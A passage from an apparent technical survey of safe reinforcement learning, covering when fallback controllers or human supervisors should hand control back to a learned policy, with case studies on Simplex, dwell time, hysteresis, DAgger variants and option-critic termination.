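| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The first 20,000 updates reduced unrecoverable actions but mostly replaced them with timeouts. Later updates mostly increased how often the rover reached the target. The 71,000 updates improved the policy more than three million additional steps of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover encountered. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so these figures do not measure how well the policy works in a new layout.

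The other main case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back delivered insulin, so the most the baseline can do is switch the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood glucose would stay above the lower safety limit of 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Control returns to the nominal policy if that policy would not trigger another switch to the baseline within the next 10 simulation time units.

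Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without the baseline, the undertrained policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained policy never did. The retrained policy's average return was also 2.9 times as high.

In the artificial pancreas, a late exit can also be dangerous, even under a proved rule. The recoverable region protects only against low glucose, so the proof does not rule out glucose rising above the upper limit of 11 mmol/L if the pump stays off too long.

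### Learning from rejected actions

When the module rejects an action, the learning algorithm can train on the replacement or on the rejected action with a penalty. Phan and colleagues compared these options on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to balance upright. They used the standard algorithms TRPO and DDPG, each with a million training steps and 1,000 test runs.

| Training example after a rejection | Average return, TRPO | Average return, DDPG | Test runs with an unrecoverable action |
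|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline's action | 113 | 62 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| A random recoverable action | 183 | 6 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The rejected action, with a penalty | 4,604 | 4,596 | 0 of 1,000 |

Recovery RL likewise trains the nominal policy on the actions it proposed, even when the fallback replaced them. A policy trained only on the replacement actions may trigger the fallback again as soon as it regains control.

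The size of the difference is partly due to the test, which ended each run at the first unrecoverable action. With the baseline active, the policies trained on replacements would have stayed safe, but the baseline would have had to intervene often.

### Hysteresis and dwell time

Engineers limit chattering mainly with hysteresis, which makes the exit test stricter than the entry test, or with a dwell time, which keeps a controller active for a minimum period. The table applies both methods to the risk estimates that caused switching at every step under Recovery RL's single threshold. The entry threshold is 0.30 in every column. The hysteresis rule returns control only when the estimate is 0.20 or below, and the dwell-time rule keeps the fallback active for at least three steps.

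| Step | Estimated risk | Single threshold | Hysteresis | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 2 | 0.28 | Nominal | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 0.33 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 4 | 0.27 | Nominal | Fallback | Nominal |

If the estimates kept alternating between 0.33 and 0.27, the system with hysteresis would never leave the fallback. The system with a dwell time would still chatter, returning every four steps instead of every two. Hysteresis can therefore delay the exit for a long time if the risk settles between the two thresholds, and a dwell time can expire when the risk has barely improved.

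In this example the dwell time applies only to the fallback. If it also applied to the nominal policy, the system would have to wait up to three steps before responding to a new danger.

A hysteresis gap can also guarantee a minimum time between switches. If the estimate changes by at most 0.05 per step, it takes at least two steps to cross a gap of 0.10. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a result of this kind for systems whose state stays within a bounded region. The guarantee may not hold for a learned risk estimate, because a small change in a camera image can make the estimate jump across the whole gap.

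When there are several baselines, the exit threshold can depend on which one is in control. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the decision module checks a proposed action against every available baseline before switching. To decide on the return, it uses only the safe region of the baseline in control.

Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) point out in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* that rapid switching can also make a system unstable, even if each controller would be stable on its own. A controller may let the system's deviation grow briefly before shrinking it. If every switch comes while the deviation is growing, it keeps increasing.

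*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition on the dwell time τ that prevents this:

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

In the usual notation, κ limits the temporary growth after a switch, and the limit on the deviation is multiplied by ρ at each step. After τ steps, the deviation is at most κρ^τ times its size at the switch, and the condition makes κρ^τ less than 1. If κ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the formula requires more than 6.2 steps. After six steps the deviation could still be up to 5% larger than at the switch, but after seven it is at least 16% smaller.

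Computing such a dwell time normally requires full knowledge of how the system behaves. For systems with linear dynamics, Chekan and colleagues instead estimate it from data and prove bounds on the error.

Another approach removes the switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the system safe. Such a system has no separate fallback to leave, so chattering does not arise, but the filter generally needs more computation than a switch.

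### The cost of a worst-case wait

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested a dwell time on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The robot's nominal policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Its fallback drove at no more than 0.5 m/s towards a point on the path 1 m ahead.

To set the exit condition, Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback 1,190,700 times from different positions and angles. They counted the robot as stable once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest case in the region they considered safe took 12.45 seconds, and this became the dwell time after every switch. The table gives results for a square-cornered track, with averages for speed and the largest deviation in 30 runs:

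| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained policy with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept both policies within the 1 m limit but removed almost all of their speed advantage over the fallback, and the combined systems strayed farther from the path than the fallback alone. The robot has to wait 12.45 seconds even if it is back on the path after two. At 0.5 m/s, it covers 6.2 m in that time, which is most of a straight section on this track. On a gently curving track, the fully trained policy kept practically all its speed, probably because it rarely triggered the fallback.

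The robot also strayed farther from the path than the simulations predicted, reaching 0.936 m after a switch when the analysis had put the limit at 0.681 m. The safety margin absorbed the error in this case. Jäger and colleagues attribute the error to sharp turns that their simulations had not covered. They suggest requiring a minimum average time between switches instead, which would allow some early returns but require stricter monitoring.

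### Proving that the switching ends

A system can remain in its recoverable region forever without finishing its task. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues proved safety for a version of Simplex that can return control. They had most difficulty proving that the program finishes, since the two controllers could alternate endlessly.

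They offer two remedies. A counter limits the number of switches. A timer sets a minimum period for the baseline and an overall deadline for returns. Both rules guarantee an end by eventually reverting to traditional Simplex, with the baseline in control permanently. The limits don't depend on the robot's progress, so they can prevent a useful return.

In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) base the limit on progress instead. Their robot has to drive to a fixed goal. A function assigns each state a level that measures the work remaining, which is never negative and is zero at the goal. While the learned policy is in control, each step must lower the level by at least a set amount. Otherwise the supervisor switches to a recovery controller, which turns the robot towards the goal and drives it there.

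The supervisor judges an action from the state it produced, so it can reject an action only after the robot has taken it. The rejected action may already have raised the level, for example by sending the robot in the wrong direction. Shahna and colleagues call this increase a debt. If recovery makes less progress than the rejected action lost, the robot can end each cycle farther from its goal than it began.

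Their rule allows a return only when three conditions hold:

- recovery has lowered the level by at least δ since it began;
- recovery has lasted for a minimum number of steps;
- the robot is in a state that the proof covers for both the learned policy and the recovery controller.

Let B_j be the level at the start of recovery number j, and let Δ be the largest possible increase from a rejected action. When control returns, the level is at most B_j − δ. Steps that the supervisor accepts can only lower it further, and the next rejected action raises it by at most Δ. The next recovery therefore starts at a level of at most

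B_{j+1} ≤ B_j − (δ − Δ)

If δ is greater than Δ, each complete cycle lowers the level by at least δ − Δ. Suppose the first recovery starts at level 20, a rejected action adds at most 3, and recovery must remove at least 5. Control can then return at 15, so the next recovery starts at 18 or lower, and the one after that at 16 or lower. Each cycle lowers the level by at least 2, and the level can't fall below zero, so there can be at most ten complete cycles.

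The actual maximum in this example is eight. The ninth recovery starts at a level of at most 4, so the controller cannot remove another 5, and recovery has to continue to the goal.

Without this condition, control might return after recovery had lowered the level by only 1. In the worst case, the starting level would then rise from 20 to 22 to 24, with no limit on the number of cycles. A dwell time alone would not prevent this, because a robot can spend the required time in recovery without making enough progress. Under this condition, the level required for a return falls from one recovery to the next, whereas a fixed exit threshold would not adapt to earlier attempts.

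The rule also limits the endless but collision-free switching that a safety critic cannot detect.

### Testing the debt rule

Shahna and colleagues compared supervisors with and without the debt rule in 20 pairs of simulated runs, using the same starting state and disturbances within each pair. All 20 runs with the rule reached the goal, as did 18 of the 20 without it. The remaining two runs ended because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue, which does not mean the robot collided with anything.

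This is weak evidence for the rule. The outcomes differed in only two pairs. The supervisor with the rule did better in both, which would happen a quarter of the time if each supervisor were equally likely to do better. The learned policy and the recovery controller also each reached the goal in all 20 runs when used alone, so the task did not require switching.

Without the rule, control returned 796 times, or about 40 times per run, and 742 of those returns came before recovery had made enough progress. With the rule, control returned 320 times, or 16 times per run, always after enough progress because the software enforced it. However, 18 of the 20 runs without the rule still succeeded, so requiring this much progress is sufficient for the proof but often unnecessary in practice.

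A third supervisor, which never returned control after a switch, failed to reach the goal in any of its 20 runs. The software's stopping rule ended all 20, so Shahna and colleagues do not treat the failures as evidence that returning control helps.

They also ran 24 trials with a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor made a decision every 50 milliseconds. Recovery began eight times, and each time the robot met the conditions and returned control to the learned policy. These trials show that the rule can run on a large machine, but they included no comparison without the rule.

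The proof that the robot reaches its goal after a limited number of switches depends on several assumptions:

- the supervisor knows the robot's exact state at each decision;
- the mathematical model covers every movement that the real robot can make, including the effects of disturbances within set limits;
- the limit on the setback holds for every rejected action, and the required repayment is larger;
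- the learned policy does not change;
- the robot starts in a state that the proof covers, and a rejected action always leaves it where the recovery controller can take over;
- valid certificates, which are checkable records of the calculations behind the proof, exist for both controllers and use the same model and settings.

Even under these assumptions, the certificate for the learned policy covers only the states at which the supervisor makes decisions, not the movement between them. A suitable certificate may also not exist for a given robot, and the method does not guarantee finding one.

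Shahna and colleagues describe how an independent program could check the certificates, but state that their experiments do not verify the conditions for the systems they tested. To apply the proof to the real robot, engineers would also need justified limits on the model's errors and a way to account for errors in the robot's estimate of its position and speed.

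## Learning the switch between controllers, or between machine and person

Under Simplex or the debt rule, an engineer decides how much clearance or progress the system needs before control returns to the nominal policy. With reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to make this decision instead. The nominal policy and the fallback stay fixed, and the agent learns only which of them should be in control in each state.

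### A problem with two actions

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) models a system that moves between a finite number of states. At each step, a switching policy picks either the untrusted controller (the nominal policy) or the safe controller (the fallback), and the chosen controller determines the next state. The designer marks some states as unsafe and sets a reward, such as 1 for each step under the nominal policy and 0 under the fallback.

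The aim is to find the switching policy with the highest expected return among those that have no chance of ever entering an unsafe state. A late exit loses reward at every step, as in option-critic, but here no amount of reward can make up for a violation.

### Two ways of looking ahead badly

A common switching rule lets the nominal policy act as long as the system would not enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. Miller and colleagues use two tiny systems to show why this rule can fail and why the usual repair is wasteful. Both systems have a start state, a middle state and an unsafe crash state that the system can never leave.

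| Current state | Controller | Next state, first system | Next state, second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fallback | Start | Start |
| Start | Nominal | Middle | Middle |
| Middle | Fallback | Crash | Crash |
| Middle | Nominal | Crash | Start |

In the first system, a rule that looks one step ahead lets the nominal policy act at the start, because the middle state is not itself unsafe. From that state both controllers lead to a crash, so the switch to the fallback comes too late. Looking any fixed number of steps ahead fails in the same way if the chain of states from which a crash is unavoidable is long enough. Used as an exit condition, the rule would allow an exit when it isn't safe.

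The usual fix is to let the nominal policy act only while the system stays in the fallback's recoverable region. This is safe, but in the second system that region contains only the start state, so the nominal policy never acts and the return is zero. The nominal policy could move back and forth between the start and middle states forever without crashing, which would earn a return of 10 at γ = 0.9.

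Using this opportunity makes the switch depend on the nominal policy behaving exactly as expected, because only that policy can prevent a crash in the middle state. The safety proof of Phan and colleagues holds for any nominal policy, even one that is still learning. A switch learned for one particular nominal policy lacks this guarantee, so engineers who retrain the policy must also retrain and recheck the switch.

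### Turning safety into reward

Miller and colleagues convert the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by changing the reward. Every step in an unsafe state now earns

p = − r_max / (γⁿ (1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest single-step reward and n is the number of states. The original rewards must all be zero or positive.

The penalty is large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could collect. No return can exceed r_max / (1 − γ), the return from collecting r_max at every step forever. If the system has no randomness and the policy depends only on the current state, the agent repeats itself as soon as it revisits a state, so it reaches an unsafe state within n − 1 steps or never. Discounting shrinks the penalty by then, but the factor γⁿ in the formula more than compensates, so any policy that enters an unsafe state has a negative return.

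A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is zero or more. If the best policy has a negative value, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, the best policy is safe, and no other safe policy does better under the original reward.

In the three-state systems with γ = 0.9, the penalty is −13.7. Using the nominal policy at the start of the first system earns at most 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 13.7, or about −9.2. Staying with the fallback earns 0, so it is the best choice. In the second system, the nominal policy never incurs the penalty and earns its full return of 10.

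The best policy needs no memory because the penalty leaves only one quantity to maximise and the current state determines what each controller would do next. A standard theorem guarantees that a problem with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

A switching policy that ignores which controller was previously active has no hysteresis, and it may switch at every step unless the reward discourages switching. To limit this chattering, a designer can penalize each switch and include the active controller in the state.

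The theorem covers requirements to avoid something, but not requirements to reach something. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the system must visit a goal at least once but earns rewards only elsewhere. Postponing the visit always raises the return slightly, and never visiting the goal breaks the requirement, so there is no best policy. A requirement that control eventually return to the nominal policy has the same form.

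If the system is random, the formula also divides the penalty by the probability of the least likely n-step path. With many states, this can make the penalty very large.

### A neural network as the switch

Miller and colleagues trained neural networks to switch controllers in five simulated scenarios, where one or more vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it. They compared them with a rule that computes every state the nominal policy could reach within a time limit. The table shows how much of the time the nominal policy was in control, averaged over 100 runs with random settings:

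| Scenario | Reachability rule (%) | Learned switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5 | 65.3 |
| Vehicle on a plane | 7.4 | 56.6 |
| Vehicle on a plane, with an obstacle | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Aircraft among buildings and terrain | 48.1 | 89.0 |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 53.8 | 46.8 |

Neither method had a safety violation in these runs, although 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. In the aircraft scenario, the network took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 180 to 190 milliseconds for the reachability rule.

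Time spent under the nominal policy doesn't measure how well the task is done. In the cruise-control task, when the reward was for keeping the right position behind the leader, the learned switch used the nominal policy only 5.6% of the time. The average distance to the leader barely changed, from 12.3 to 11.6.

Replacing the exact solution with a network loses the safety guarantee. The theorem requires a finite list of states and a policy's true value. Training only estimates that value from a limited number of simulated runs, so a non-negative estimate doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Miller and colleagues tested each network after every round of training and chose the best performer among those that were safe in the tests.

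They also replaced n in the penalty with the maximum length of an episode. For 400 steps at γ = 0.995, this gives a penalty of about −1,485. With 10,000 states, the original formula would give about −10²⁴, far too large for practical training. The smaller penalty discourages violations within an episode, but during training the agent never sees what happens afterwards.

The network may not find the best policy either. In the two scenarios where the reachability rule used the nominal policy more than the network did, Miller and colleagues conclude that training produced a switch that was safe but not optimal.

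Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, leave less to learning. They verify a simple linear fallback and use an optimisation procedure only to choose the switching threshold. For a quadcopter with tilt η and rotation speed ω, the fallback's command is

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

The fallback takes over if the nominal policy's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. At η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.31, so a command of 0.2 is allowed, while 0.4 triggers the fallback. The nominal policy regains control at the first step where the difference is within the threshold. Across eight control systems, these switches corrected every unsafe command, and an earlier method intervened about 1.5 times as often. But the rule uses the same threshold for switching in both directions, so it does not prevent chattering, which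 is rapid switching back and forth.

All these methods keep both controllers fixed. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) instead switches between a working baseline and a policy that is still learning. It phases out the baseline by the end of training, so the finished agent has no fallback and needs no exit condition.

### Getting control back from a person

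A person can also serve as the fallback. In imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying a person's actions, the robot can hand over control when it needs help and resume later. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trained a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount, and used this prediction to switch control in both directions. The classifier often returned control to the robot too soon.

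*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the classifier for ceding control to a person but replaces the condition for returning control to the robot. While the person is in control, the program compares the person's actions with those the robot would have taken. The robot regains control only when the actual difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. This creates hysteresis, and classifier errors can no longer end the person's turn.

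They measure the burden on the person as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs. If the person takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs only 4L + 20. When a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

An experiment with a physical robot isolates the effect of the exit condition, because SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used the same condition for requesting help. The robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and LazyDAgger in 8 of 10, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, although the person performed more actions (43 compared with 34). Five of SafeDAgger's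 failures happened because the robot ran out of actions after short interventions, while both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't request help.

Agreement on one action is limited evidence that a robot is ready to act alone. A robot and a person may both move an arm towards a peg and then differ during insertion, where precision matters. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore also estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task alone, and defines risk as 1 minus the discounted probability of success under the robot's own policy. It measures how unfamiliar a state is by how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do there.

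- The robot cedes control if the state is too unfamiliar or the risk is too high.
- It regains control if its action is close to the person's and the risk is below a stricter threshold.

The person takes over if either test fails, and the robot resumes only after both pass. Unlike Recovery RL's safety critic, the risk test also detects when the robot is safe but unable to finish its task.

The designer specifies how often the robot may ask for help, rather than setting the thresholds directly. With a budget of 1%, the robot cedes control when its risk is above the 99th percentile for the states it has visited, and regains control only when its risk is below the median. The discount makes the test for regaining control stricter early in a task, because a distant success counts for less even when it is certain.

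In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. With a person available, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 trials. During training, however, the person performed about 44 actions per successful episode, compared with 13 under LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues attribute the extra actions to the cautious exit condition.

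They also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests for help, the participants played a card-matching game. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and decided for themselves when to take over and when to return control. The table gives averages per session:

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
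| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

The robots completed more tasks under ThriftyDAgger's rule than when people chose when to return control, even though those people had nothing else to do. To return control well, a person has to guess how the robot will behave next, which is harder when watching three robots. ThriftyDAgger changes both when the person takes control and when they return it, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the timing of the return.

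### Learning who should be in control

The thresholds in these methods follow a fixed recipe. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, learn the whole switching policy from costs. Each step has three costs:

total cost = cost of what happens + cost of using this driver + cost of switching drivers

The switching policy depends on the current state and on who was in control at the previous step. The switching cost works like a deliberation cost, so it also produces hysteresis.

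The algorithm starts without knowing how the person and the machine behave in each state. Before each episode, it finds which behaviours are consistent with its records and plans as if the most favourable of them were true. It therefore gives control to a driver, human or machine, whose ability in some state is still uncertain, and stops doing so if the results are bad. Unlike a cautious fallback, it tries returning control early.

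Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the total extra cost compared with the best switching policy. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, regret after T steps is at most

L |S| √(|A| T)

where L is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 times as many steps, the bound is only about 10 times as large, so the average extra cost per step falls towards zero.

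In simulated driving, the machine had trained on empty roads, and the simulated person was better in heavy traffic. The algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and the person in heavy traffic. The experiment had about 1,875 states, three actions and 20,000 episodes of ten steps, for which the formula gives a bound of about 14.5 million. Hitting a car at every step would give a total penalty of only 2 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful here, and the evidence for the algorithm comes from the simulation.

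A regret bound also limits the total harm from mistakes, but not the harm from any single one. The algorithm lets the machine try a situation and learns from its failure that the machine can't handle it. This is acceptable when the failure is a scraped bumper, but not when it is a fatal crash.

### Trying alone before calling for help

Robots can need less human help if they first try to recover on their own. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) is such a system for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera.

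1. The navigation policy compresses each image into a short code. Training keeps the codes of familiar scenes close to a standard distribution, so a code far from it indicates an unfamiliar scene.
2. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system produces a heat map of the parts of the image responsible.
3. If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse.
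4. Once the scene is familiar again, the navigation policy resumes.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, the robot stops and calls for help.

Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each type of failure and compared the system with a version that picked its recovery actions at random:

| Failure | Correct response | With heat map (%) | Random recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | Call for help | 100 | 100 |
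| Dead end | Call for help | 95 | 75 |
| Obstruction the robot can get around | Recover | 75 | 55 |
| Moving obstacle close by | Recover | 85 | 55 |

The robot detected the third kind of failure every time but recovered in only 75% of trials, because errors in the heat map sometimes guided it back into the obstruction. Familiarity is also an incomplete exit condition, because a robot that turns away from a blocked path may see a familiar corridor, resume, and head for the same blockage again.

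Using InFeR, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without help, recovering from three failures. The trials counted a correct call for help as a success and did not measure what happened afterwards. InFeR has no rule for returning control to the robot after a person takes over.

### When nobody answers

People may be slow to respond, absent or already busy. The LazyDAgger formula counts the burden that a slow switch puts on the person, but not the danger to the robot, because Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause during the handover. This is reasonable for handling fabric on a table, but not for driving, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres if a person takes five seconds to respond.

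Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this unreliability in the switching decision. Let Δ be the extra future cost if the machine keeps control instead of the person. Switching costs the person h and the machine a, and p is the probability that an attempt by the person to take over unprompted succeeds. Compared with letting the machine continue, the expected costs are:

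- h − pΔ if the person tries to take over unprompted;
- h + a − Δ if the machine asks and the person takes over.

The best choice is the option with the lower value if that value is below zero. Otherwise, the machine should continue. The paper's test uses h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. If p is 0.7, the person should step in once Δ exceeds 0.43, and the machine should ask once Δ exceeds 0.67. If p is below h / (h + a), which is 0.6 here, the machine should never rely on the person to step in unprompted, and it should ask once Δ exceeds 0.5. The published conditions need correcting in this case because, with p = 0.3, they make the machine ask once Δ exceeds 0.29, even though asking is worse than continuing until Δ exceeds 0.5.

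The person should return control only when the machine would be cheaper by at least h + a, or 0.5.

In a simulated drone task, this method had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. A rule that switched in both directions at the same tracking error had an average cost of 55.3. The person was simulated by a simple controller with preset values of p, so the test shows the benefit of knowing how reliable someone is but doesn't show how to estimate it. The model also assumes that a person who is asked to take over always does, which would be false for a driver who had fallen asleep.

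Handing over to a person is most justified when the fallback can keep the system safe while it waits. A stopped warehouse robot loses only time if nobody answers for ten minutes, and a person may solve a problem that neither of its controllers can. Remote assistance for driverless cars also depends on the car being able to wait safely. If the fallback can't keep the system safe during the wait, as when an aircraft is running out of fuel, the system needs a way to finish without help.

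Another remedy is a helper that is always available. In *Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the helper is GPT-6 Astra, a large AI model that reasons well but is slow and expensive to run. A robot policy does the fine work, and a smaller model checks after each short segment whether the policy should continue. If progress stalls, control passes directly to the helper.

The helper decides when to return control in the same response as its next movements, because it has information about what its correction was meant to achieve. The policy then runs for at least one segment before the smaller model can intervene again, which acts as a short dwell time. Liu and colleagues report that this method performed best overall among those they compared, with fewer calls to the expensive model. Returning control on time still depends on the helper recognising that it has finished. GPT-6 Astra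 often failed to do so in the customer-support tests, and the same error here would make the helper return control late.

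## Does maximising reward teach a useful ending?

The case for using reward to learn termination conditions depends largely on option-critic, whose results improve as researchers give it more options. In September 2026, Liu and Jing published an analysis arguing that the learned termination conditions do not contribute to this improvement. If they are right, a designer can't expect reward alone to produce a good termination condition for a fallback policy.

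### Why the learned rule ends every option

Option-critic raises β wherever choosing afresh is worth more than continuing. Liu and Jing work out the rule that this training approaches. It continues option o in state s only if Q(s, o) is greater than V(s), and ends it otherwise. Their argument then takes four steps:

1. An agent that chooses afresh picks the option with the highest estimated value, so V(s) equals the largest Q.
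2. The current option is one of those options, so its Q cannot be greater than V(s).
3. The condition for continuing therefore never holds, and the option ends at every step.
4. The agent does exactly what it would have done with β fixed at 1.

Suppose one option is worth 8.2 and another 8.0. Whichever one the agent is running, the rule ends it and the agent picks the option worth 8.2, even if it was already running that one. An agent with β fixed at 1 would make the same choices. Continuing on a tie would make little difference, because the agent would keep an option with the same estimated value as the one it would have picked.

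The agent can still leave a fallback at the right moment because it compares the options at every step. The argument shows only that a separately learned ending adds nothing to that comparison.

### How the rule can block exploration

The first step of the argument fails if the agent explores, because an exploring agent sometimes picks an option that doesn't have the highest estimate. Liu and Jing study this case in a model with a single state. The agent scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current step and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. An option's score is that of its best-scoring action. The agent chooses options by these scores, but the ending rule compares the average rewards without the bonus.

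In their example, the good option pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, while the bad option always pays 0.5. Each has two actions, and the agent starts by trying every action once. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option pay nothing. By the seventh step, the agent has tried each of the bad option's actions twice, and the figures are:

| | Good option | Bad option |
|---|---|---|
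| True average reward | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average so far | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 1.97 | 1.39 |
| Score | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The good option has the higher score, so the agent would now try it again. But the bad option is running, and the ending rule continues it because 0.50 is greater than 0. The agent never tries the good option again, so that option's average stays at 0 and the agent loses 0.25 per step forever.

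After T steps, the expected regret, here the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, satisfies

learned rule: regret ≥ (T − 2) / 64

always ending: regret ≤ 64 ln T + 2.15

The learned rule's loss grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T, written Ω(T), while the loss of the agent that always ends its options grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of T, written O(log T). After a million steps, the learned rule has lost at least 15,600 and the other agent at most 890. The bounds cross at about 44,000 steps, so they don't prove a difference in shorter runs.

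Starting afresh in each episode does not solve the problem. In a second example, every episode begins with a step where only the bad option is available, so that option is always running when the agent first has a choice. A fallback is similar, because its entry condition forces it to start. If the good option stands for the nominal policy, two unlucky early returns can keep the agent in its fallback in every later episode.

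This result is compatible with the 1999 theorem that interrupting an option cannot lower its value. Liu and Jing point out that the theorem assumes exact values and a fixed policy for choosing options. Here the agent estimates the values from experience, and the ending rule limits which experience it gets.

The same blocking can occur in the original method of Bacon and colleagues, where random picks put V slightly below the value of the best option. If two options are worth 8.0 and 7.0 and the agent picks between them at random 10% of the time, V is 7.95. The better option is worth more than V, so its β falls and the agent has fewer occasions to pick at random.

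Liu and Jing also prove that an agent that ends its option at every step is equivalent to an ordinary agent whose actions are pairs of an option and an action. It can therefore inherit a known guarantee that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee applies to an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with optimistic values, so it does not cover option-critic.

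### Learned endings against forced endings

To test the theory, Liu and Jing trained two versions of option-critic in Four Rooms. One learned β as usual, and the other had β fixed at 1, so it chose an option again after every move. They ran both versions on the same 350 seeds, with several kinds of random disturbance to the agent's movements. They also trained neural-network versions with 50 seeds on a continuous map of the same rooms, where the agent either moved directly or controlled its acceleration.

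The table shows how learning the endings changed the average number of steps to the goal over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes. Negative figures mean fewer steps with learned endings.

| Environment | 2 options (%) | 4 options (%) | 8 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −23.8 | +0.7 | +11.1 |
| Slips to a neighbouring cell, probability 1/3 | −11.6 | −0.9 | +29.9 |
| Slips to a neighbouring cell, probability 1/2 | −18.8 | +4.8 | +37.0 |
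| Jumps to a random cell, probability 1/3 | −20.0 | +1.8 | +29.9 |
| Jumps to a random cell, probability 1/2 | −14.6 | +5.0 | +20.6 |
| Neural network, direct movement | +5.3 | +0.3 | −29.0 |
| Neural network, acceleration | −1.0 | +0.2 | +16.4 |

In the grid, learned endings helped with two options, made little difference with four and hurt with eight. Liu and Jing argue that an agent with eight options has more to explore, so blocking exploration harms it more. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure how often the learned rule blocked a choice. In the neural versions, learned endings neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt, and with eight options the uncertainty is wide enough that they could have done either.

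The two-option column is the most relevant to fallbacks, since many systems have just a nominal policy and one fallback. In that column, learned endings did better in all five grid environments. A second experiment did not confirm this advantage. The agent received a reward of −1 for every move, and after all learning had stopped, Liu and Jing calculated each policy's expected number of steps exactly. With two options, the expected number was 821.4 for learned endings and 822.3 for forced endings. However, both agents reached the goal within the 1,000-step limit only about 20% of the time.

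In the same experiment, going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4 when endings were learned, and from 963.2 to 122.5 when every option was forced to end after one step. Adding options therefore helped about as much in both cases.

### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns its actions. In the original Four Rooms settings, a single update can make an option almost certain to take a particular action in a state. If four actions are equally likely and the agent estimates that one is 0.008 better than average, that action's probability rises to 71%. With an estimate of 0.032, it exceeds 99.9%.

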